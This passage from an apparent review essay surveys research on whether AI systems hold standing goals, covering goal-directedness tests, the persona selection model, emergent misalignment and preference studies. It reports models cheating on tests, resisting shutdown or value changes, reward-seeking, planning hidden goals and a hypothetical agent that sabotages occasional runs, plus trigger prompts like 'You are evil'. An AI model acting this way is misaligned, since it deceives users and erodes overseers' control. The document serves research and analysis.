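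Soares's defenders replied that the model and the scaffolding together still steer towards X, so the combined system wants X. This is true by Soares's definition of wanting, but it makes the conclusion much less worrying. If users can rewrite the target, the main danger is a careless or malicious user. The system's own aims could conflict with everyone's only if its target stayed the same when the instructions changed, and success at long tasks doesn't show that it would.

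A later review of Soares's essay made the best case for it. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, but investors see this as a flaw to fix. If investors get what they want, that reassurance disappears. The reviewer nevertheless saw several ways for a capable agent to be safe. It could want to finish the project but want more strongly to act with integrity. It could be built with a drive to finish that doesn't extend to betraying people. Or people could decline to build fully autonomous systems. The first two don't require AI systems to lack goals.

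### Ngo's six components, applied to a coding agent

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo treated having goals as a matter of degree and divided goal-directed agency into six abilities, each of which can be stronger or weaker in a given system. A typical coding agent in late 2026, asked to fix a slow website, is much stronger in some of these abilities than in others.

| Ability | What it involves | The coding agent |
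|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Partial: it can allow for the load that its own tests put on the site |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | High: it can work through dozens of steps |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | High within the job: it compares fixes by how much they speed up the site |
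| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | Low: it seldom looks beyond the site and the current job |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | Moderate within a job, low between jobs for different users |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | High: it reads error messages and tries something else |

Ngo thought a coherent agent need not keep one goal forever, but it must keep a goal for more than a few minutes. Coding agents now do this, though their goals are mostly small in scale. Ngo gave the example of a person who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people don't usually think that way, because "get a coffee" means getting one in the normal way. An AI system could treat all its goals like this. But people evolved in small groups and some now plan centuries ahead, so goals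 learned on small tasks can grow. Ngo also expected developers to aim for larger-scale goals, because jobs such as running a company require them.

Ngo thinks intelligence doesn't automatically bring these six abilities, and that training has to select for them. In 2020, Ngo could imagine language models that answered questions no human expert could but had none of these abilities. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning on software tasks, which directly rewards planning and flexibility. This training directly rewards coherence between tasks only if the score on one task depends on what the system did in another. A standing goal could still appear as a side effect, much as people's long-term ambitions did.

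An agent's saved notes can also give it some coherence from one job to the next, because an aim written there can outlast the task. But people can read and delete the notes, which is far easier than finding and removing a goal stored in billions of weights.

### Useful systems with weak goals

Grace argued that a system could be very useful while being only weakly goal-directed. No physical machine can calculate the best action in every situation, so AI Impacts describes all real agents, including people, as "pseudo-agents". They range from a thermostat to a system that would fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Near the weak end, Grace imagined a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably but would never look for strange new ways to keep it tidy,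 such as locking the family out.

Buyers have reasons to want stronger agents than this, but if a slight error in a maximiser's goal leads to terrible results, smaller errors should cause trouble for customers long before any catastrophe. Grace therefore expected the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what their users want without too many side effects. Employers make a similar choice when they prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways. Grace conceded that buyers would still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on other people.

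The household robot isn't an answer to Soares, because it would fail at the first problem its rules didn't cover. Today's coding agents routinely handle such problems, so they are further along the range than the robot. Another of Grace's examples, an AI system that makes Walmart more profitable, is more relevant to them. The system could plan and forecast as a good manager would, without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains with nanotechnology. It could overcome obstacles, but only in ways its role normally allows. Neither the coherence arguments nor Soares's argument rules out such a system.

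### A test in a maze

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. An agent may pursue a goal and fail, or achieve it while pursuing something else that required the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as well as its actions. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model with public weights, to move through mazes to a marked square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze as text.

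The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. The researchers generated ten mazes for each combination, ran the agent ten times on each, and compared its steps with the shortest route. The agent's steps were optimal 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

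The researchers then added a locked door that blocked the way and a key to open it. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

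The agent's attraction to the key is the part of the experiment most relevant to standing goals, because it didn't come from the user's instructions. It evidently came from training and carried over into a task where the key was useless. But a habit of walking towards keys is very different from a plan to collect them, and the attraction was weak. In runs without a door, the agent ignored the key most of the time and reached the goal 99% of the time.

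The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that tries to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the agent's errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, though any inaccurate map would make some wrong steps look right by chance. Overall, more of the agent's steps were right in the real maze (87%) than in the reconstruction (83%).

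Another probe predicted the agent's next five moves from the model's activity before it began to reason. It got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the very next move more accurately (66% instead of 42%) but was worse at predicting five or more moves. The model evidently held some information about its route in advance. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish that this information caused the agent's actions, because changing the activity in a single layer of the network didn't affect what the agent did.

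The user supplied the goal in every run, and each run ended when the agent reached the goal or ran out of steps. The results are good evidence that a language model can represent and pursue a goal it is given, but they don't show whether any goal would remain after the task ended.

### Whether failures are systematic or random

If an agent had a standing goal that differed from its users' goals, its failures should tend in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are. They ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

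error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose someone asks two systems, four times each, to set a room to 20 degrees. The first sets it to 23 every time, so its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. The second alternates between 17 and 23, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 9. Their total error is the same, but only the first looks like it is aiming for a different temperature. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first system and 100% for the second.

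Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its failures that was due to variance. The pattern also held across repeated attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. The longer attempts were less consistent with each other than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

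The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed as random as before or became more random. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

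Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue that very few of the possible ways for a complex system to behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal, so nobody should expect AI to do so without considerable effort. But developers are making that effort, because they train agents to finish long tasks and customers pay for reliability. One simple remedy for inconsistency is to average several answers to the same question, which divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging is much less useful for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

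The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. For example, a model trained to please users might flatter them more and more consistently.

A high variance also doesn't rule out a standing goal that rarely affects behaviour. Suppose an agent sabotages one run in every hundred, always for the same purpose, and researchers score sabotage as 1 and normal work as 0. Its average score is 0.01, so its bias² is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.0099. By this measure, 99% of its error is incoherent. To distinguish it from an agent that fails at random, researchers would have to check whether its failures across different tasks served the same end.

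## Why AI systems behave like people, and how far

Language models sometimes describe themselves as though they were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that AI systems behave like people because a language model learns to simulate many characters by predicting human text, and post-training then selects and refines one of them. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They take credit for the name and for collecting the evidence, but not for the idea. If they are right, any standing goals an AI system has will probably be ones that people recognise. A dangerous system would be ambitious,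 paranoid or resentful, and people could anticipate its behaviour roughly as they anticipate each other's.

### From predicting text to playing a character

The first step is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose the text is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so a model that predicts such stories well has to represent both. Predicting a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum well also requires representing what the people involved want and know. This would explain why a base model can write in almost any voice.

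A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Developers give it the text of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it predicts what the Assistant would write next. In 2021, Anthropic researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The Assistant was helpful in all of them, so the most probable continuation was another helpful reply.

According to the persona selection model, post-training changes the network's picture of the Assistant, including its personality, beliefs and goals. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that produces it, much as readers distinguish a novel's hero from the novelist. They think it reasonable to describe the Assistant in human terms, even if describing the network that way would be a mistake.

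The strictest version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about the character:

P(character given response) ∝ P(response given character) × P(character).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Characters who would likely have given the response become more probable, and the others become less probable. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches models some new things, but it does explain several experimental results that would otherwise be puzzling.

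### How insecure code can produce a malicious character

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning about it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

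Some invented numbers illustrate how the persona selection model explains this. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. The conscientious programmer leaves an undisclosed flaw in 2% of answers, and the malicious one in 50%. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. A malicious programmer is also more likely to give harmful advice about other things, so the change spreads beyond code. Real models have more than two possible characters, including careless and sarcastic ones, so training needn't make every answer malicious.

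Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both programmers would supply it, so the answer leaves the probability of malice at 1%. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but added a request for it to each prompt, the broad misalignment didn't appear. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Anthropic found that it also worked for cheating, where explicitly asking the model to cheat during training removed its expressed desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

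Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, so it doesn't depend on a company's post-training. This fits the theory that the characters come from pre-training. The theory fits less well with another of their results, that misaligned answers became more common when the model was asked to answer in the format of computer code, which was closer to the training examples. People don't usually become more malicious when they are asked to write code, so some of what the model learned looks like a habit tied to a certain kind of text rather than a change of character.

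Inoculation also doesn't stop the model from learning the bad behaviour. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the model as malicious and evil. The model behaved well without that instruction, but the words "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree. The model had learned to play a malicious character in certain contexts, and an ordinary user could create one of those contexts by accident.

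*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether characters in fiction could change the Assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

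This result fits poorly with the persona selection model, as *Story Imprinting* acknowledges. The model wrote the stories because a user asked for them, and by the logic of the school play, writing about a saboteur on request shouldn't imply that the writer is one. But another experiment supports the broader idea that the network represents the Assistant as similar to certain people. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When the researchers used a system prompt to make the model unhelpful, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

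Preferences spread in the same way. In other stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hinted at the character's dislike of them by describing fingers that paused over the keys. No character said they disliked spreadsheets or refused to work on one. After training on these stories, an open-weight model called Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks over others.

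### Emotional language and shared features

Claude models often express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language. Gemini made worse decisions in the game when it expressed panic, so training for good play probably didn't produce the panic either. The simplest explanation is that the network predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would write.

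Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an attempt to find the mechanism responsible. Researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each one. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion, and then looked for those patterns in other prompts. When a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the stated dose approached a lethal level.

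The patterns also affect what the model does. The researchers gave it programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. It cheated more often when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less often when they strengthened "calm". With "desperate" strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical, so emotional language doesn't reliably show whether the pattern is active. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

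These patterns came from pre-training, but post-training changed how often they were active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns more active and the "enthusiastic" pattern less active. When the model writes a story, the same patterns follow the emotions of whichever character it is writing about, so they aren't specific to the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could identify emotional content as accurately in base models as in versions trained to follow instructions, which is further evidence that the patterns began in pre-training.

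Other traits work similarly. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns, called features. Marks and colleagues describe features that are active when people in the pre-training text are sarcastic or sycophantic. Injecting these features makes the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic too. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one feature with a particularly strong effect on bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. This direction already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

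Marks and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. Features inherited from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features learned in post-training, so researchers may mostly find the human-like ones. One study did find features that existed only after post-training, but they made up less than 1% of the total.

Some behaviour doesn't look human at all. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the network's limited ability to portray the character, as when a novelist who is bad at chemistry has a brilliant chemist say that water boils at 50°C. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support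 and strange behaviour can be blamed on the network's limits. Experiments such as rewording the training prompt are more informative than further observation, because their results could easily have contradicted the theory.

### What might lie behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else could influence what the system does. Marks and colleagues compare several possibilities.

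| Picture | What drives the system's behaviour | Would understanding the Assistant be enough to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked alien | The network has strange aims of its own and plays the Assistant when that serves them | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism switches between characters to get whatever training rewarded | Not when it switches |
| Actor | Another human-like character is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the role |
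| Story | The network simulates a whole plot, which could end with the Assistant's corruption | No |
| Neutral simulator | The network runs the character and has no aims | Yes |

AI researchers often call the masked alien a "shoggoth", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Marks and colleagues call the idea of a neutral simulator the "operating system" view. Such a simulator doesn't control the Assistant to pursue goals of its own, just as the laws of physics don't control people to pursue any goal.

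The router, the least familiar picture, shows how a system could mislead people even if none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the system to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing.

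Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of an AI assistant's agency comes from its character. First, post-training may add little new and mostly bring out abilities the base model already had. Second, training tends to reuse what the network already has, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals needs only small changes to become a helpful agent. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour with no human characters to copy. Programs that started with random weights reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games.

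When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest, much as a base model would. It didn't write a poem or pursue a project of its own. They count this as evidence against an alien with strong aims, but only in typical cases, since an alien that acted only when it had something to gain might respond to this request in the same way.

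### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also report a test in which a trained model didn't behave like a neutral simulator. They wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it came up heads, the Assistant would have to calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice. If it came up tails, it would have to write a program for releasing toxic chemicals into a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word. It gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%.

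The researchers repeated this with five tasks that Claude had preferred in earlier tests and five that it had tended to avoid. They paired each preferred task with each avoided one and swapped heads and tails, which made 50 versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally gave a much higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The base model that Anthropic made it from usually gave probabilities close to 50%.

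The coin result was part of the user's message, so a neutral simulator whose training had changed only the Assistant would still give heads and tails equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the network's predictions about something outside the character. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as in the masked-alien picture. It might have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes, in which case the character would still be the only source of agency.

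The test can't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show that the model would do anything to get its preferred result, because it gave up nothing by predicting heads. In the published example, the avoided task was also extremely harmful, so the model might have been avoiding dangerous text rather than a job it disliked. The same model always changed the subject when researchers gave it an unfinished list of instructions for making anthrax, even though they hadn't presented the list as a conversation with the Assistant.

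### The case that AI drives are alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI training to produce something much stranger than a human-like character. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this training to natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel could instead hoard nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but it would need a brain sophisticated enough to understand winter, food and reproduction. An instinct to bury nuts worked and was much easier to evolve.

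Human tastes have a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for sweetness, which usually led them to nutritious food. The liking remained after people invented sweets and soft drinks, even though it no longer served its original purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares call such desires brittle proxies and count friendship and love of beauty among them.

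AI training also keeps whatever mechanism most easily produces a good score, whether or not its designers intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares give flattery as an example. Developers wanted models to help people, but often rewarded answers that people said they liked. The training data didn't separate the two aims, and some models developed an impulse to flatter users, even those who were losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to end up with many such impulses, which together would lead it to pursue something people would find pointless.

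Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) disputes their book's analogy between natural selection and AI training. Natural selection couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" during pre-training, before developers start to shape its behaviour, so those concepts are more likely to end up among its motives.

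The point is especially strong against the example of taste, because Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human sweet tooth by our ancestors' lack of a concept of nutrition. But a model that can explain the difference between helping people and pleasing them can still have learned to flatter them, so having the right concept isn't enough. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a value without being motivated by it.

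However, flattery is a familiar human fault, so it is better evidence that training misses its target than that the resulting system is alien. Carlsmith says something similar about more serious misbehaviour. When AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly seemed to be pursuing goals people can understand, such as finishing a task, preventing harm or surviving. He hadn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI system going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he thought that could change quickly.

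Carlsmith also objects that some people treat each case of bizarre behaviour as evidence that AI is alien but ignore the many cases in which a model behaves sensibly in a situation its developers didn't train it for. He thinks both should count as evidence. He adds that a messy tangle of internal mechanisms doesn't make a system alien, because human behaviour also comes from one. In his view, a system is alien to the extent that its overall behaviour differs from a person's.

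Carlsmith nevertheless concedes that if people really understood how current systems make decisions, the systems' motives might well turn out to be quite alien and to cause strange behaviour in many realistic situations. He got a "creepy" impression of an alien mind from the written reasoning of models that Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for scheming, and he expects the strangeness to persist or grow. Alien motives would also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, although he argues that they needn't make it dangerous. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about what follows from alien motives than about whether AI has them.

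### Whether more reinforcement learning makes AI less human-like

Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from small amounts of extra training or from models released in 2025. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains why this could take models further from human text. Training a model to imitate worked examples penalises it for departing from their human language, but a check that scores only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning before it in ordinary language. The most advanced models increasingly use words in non-standard ways, and people sometimes can't read their reasoning at all.

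*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a short online essay, treats unreadable reasoning as evidence that strong reinforcement learning does more than select a character. If training only made a model more like a helpful person and less like a rude one, its reasoning should still read like a person's. But unreadable reasoning doesn't imply strange goals, since a mathematician's private notes can also be unreadable. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts that reasoning will stay readable. It should if the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts, but it could take any form if the network treats it as scratch work for simulating the Assistant.

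Measurements inside models have mostly found smaller changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features through training and found slow, slight changes, mostly in features related to formatting in the network's later layers. Adjusting those features by hand recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. Researchers disagree about whether this holds generally. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes one study that found no fundamentally new reasoning patterns after reinforcement learning and another in which much longer training produced strategies absent from the base model. If the amount of training explains the difference, results from short runs don't reliably predict those from the largest runs.

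The broadest test of human-likeness, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), used nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in psychology experiments. It measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did, and compared base models with their post-trained versions. The base models nearly always predicted people better. The average gaps were small by the usual standards of psychology, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

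The gap has grown, however. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so post-training caused the widening. Post-trained models' single most likely answers also matched people's less often, so the effect wasn't only due to more uniform answers. But post-training can also improve predictions. Centaur, which researchers trained on earlier psychology experiments, became better at predicting people even in new tasks.

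These results are weaker evidence against a human-like character than they appear. Developers train the Assistant to be knowledgeable and careful, and the answers of a knowledgeable, careful person would also be poor predictors of an average participant's mistakes. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. In reasoning, people rely on shortcuts that lead to errors, and post-training teaches models to avoid them, but better reasoning provides little evidence about a system's goals.

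*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave models a task in which they chose their own goals while learning. The models chose differently from people, and instructions to act like a human participant made little difference. In a second kind of task, most models again differed from people, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to theirs. Reinforcement learning may make models less flexible in playing characters. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks stuck less closely to an assigned character. When asked to solve mathematics problems as a kindergartener would, they tended to fall back on standard solutions.

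The most direct evidence about aims concerns reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the system believes its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving models contrasting beliefs about what the grader wants. If a model's behaviour changes with the belief, it is pleasing the grader rather than acting on a settled value. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which summarises the work, reports that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking. The router picture predicts something like this, because a simple mechanism could switch to whichever behaviour scores well. But some students care only about the exam, so reward-seeking could equally be a trait of the human-like character.

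Training AI systems for unfamiliar work could make them even less like people. Marks and colleagues suggest that a human-like character might suit a system badly if developers trained it to interpret genetic data or industrial sensor readings directly, or to run machinery in hundreds of factories at once, since no person in the training text has done those things. *The Persona Selection Model* reports no sign that the theory became less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but Marks and colleagues think it could in future.

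*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, applies the same concern to superintelligence. Human text contains no real example of a kind, superintelligent being, so a network would have to guess how the Assistant would behave as one. The essay concludes that the network would end up with different values from people, because it would develop them through vast numbers of programming and mathematics problems rather than through experience and reflection. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own minds would have no example to follow either. Another expected the motives that training had strengthened to persist as the system improved, so it would never have to invent a superintelligent character. On that view, the greater danger is a flaw that was present all along but shows only once the system has power.

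### Designing the character

AI systems could also become more human-like, or at least closer to a character that people have chosen. A language model gets its motives from text, which developers can select and add to, whereas a digital copy of a human brain would get them from a particular person. Training text now includes a lot about earlier AI systems. Marks and colleagues think descriptions of past chatbots already influence how new ones behave, so each generation may help define the character of the next.

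Much of the older writing about AI sets a bad example for AI systems. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Nothing in Claude's training plausibly rewarded making paperclips, but they are a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world, so the model had apparently supplied the goal that a fictional AI would have. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training data. In a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of harmful AI made it behave worse.

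Anthropic has also written a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues see it partly as a way to create a type of character that fiction lacks. Most admirable people in novels don't want anyone to switch them off or rewrite their personality, and they have never had to cooperate with thousands of copies of themselves. An AI system modelled only on such people might resist things its developers need to do, causing a conflict that a less human-like character would avoid.

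The persona selection model also implies that developers can accidentally teach a model bad traits. If they train it to say it doesn't know its instructions when it does, the network may learn that the Assistant is a liar. Training it to say that it can't reveal them would avoid this. Similarly, a model trained to deny having emotions might learn to play a character that hides them. This is a prediction from the theory, though Anthropic's work on emotion patterns raises the same concern.

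*Story Imprinting* adds that who behaves well in a story may matter as much as the behaviour itself. A good deed by a character who doesn't resemble the Assistant may have little effect, and developers don't fully know which characters do resemble it. In one experiment, two sets of characters differed only in which university they were connected with. The Assistant took more habits, and in another experiment more moral beliefs, from those connected with elite universities such as Yale and Cambridge, though nobody seems to have designed it to resemble them.

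## Whether AI systems want or need anything

A model that plays a human-like character will express likes and dislikes, because people do. Whether it wants anything depends on whether wanting means being disposed to choose something, being motivated to work for it, or feeling a desire for it. Suppose someone says they prefer opera to football. They have the disposition if they pick opera whenever a friend offers them a choice of tickets, the motivation if they also queue in the rain for tickets, and the felt desire if they long to be there.

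People often have a disposition to choose something, the motivation to work for it, or a felt desire for it without the others. Someone might always pick a black pen over a blue one but never cross the road to get it. An AI system that ranked its own survival above a person's, but made no effort to survive, would compete with people only if they let it decide such matters. A system whose preferences motivated effort could compete with people even if they didn't let it decide. Researchers have tested language models for dispositions to choose and for motivated effort, but there is no accepted test for felt desire.

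### Preferences between imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices form a consistent ranking. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, then looked for the utilities that best fitted each model's choices. In their method, the probability that a model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

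P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the standard function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, and the two variances add up to 1, the model picks *x* 84% of the time.

Utility functions fit the choices of larger models better, and those choices formed cycles less often. In a cycle, a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the pattern that money pumps exploit. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

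Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to rank gaining power by force lower than smaller models did, but were also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a ranking matters to a model. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models ranked possible recipients of donations very consistently. But the models were also almost perfectly consistent when asked to put the same names in alphabetical order, which is no evidence of a preference for that order.

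Forcing a model to choose can also produce preferences that it doesn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were one of these neutral options.

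The remaining answers predicted what models chose in moral dilemmas much better than forced answers did. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But for many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could also answer neutrally about the dilemmas. Forced choices therefore seem to overstate how many preferences a model has, although a few preferences are strong enough to appear even when the model can easily answer neutrally.

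None of these answers had consequences for the model, so they are stated preferences, even when a model gives them very consistently.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius or sorting words alphabetically. Others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

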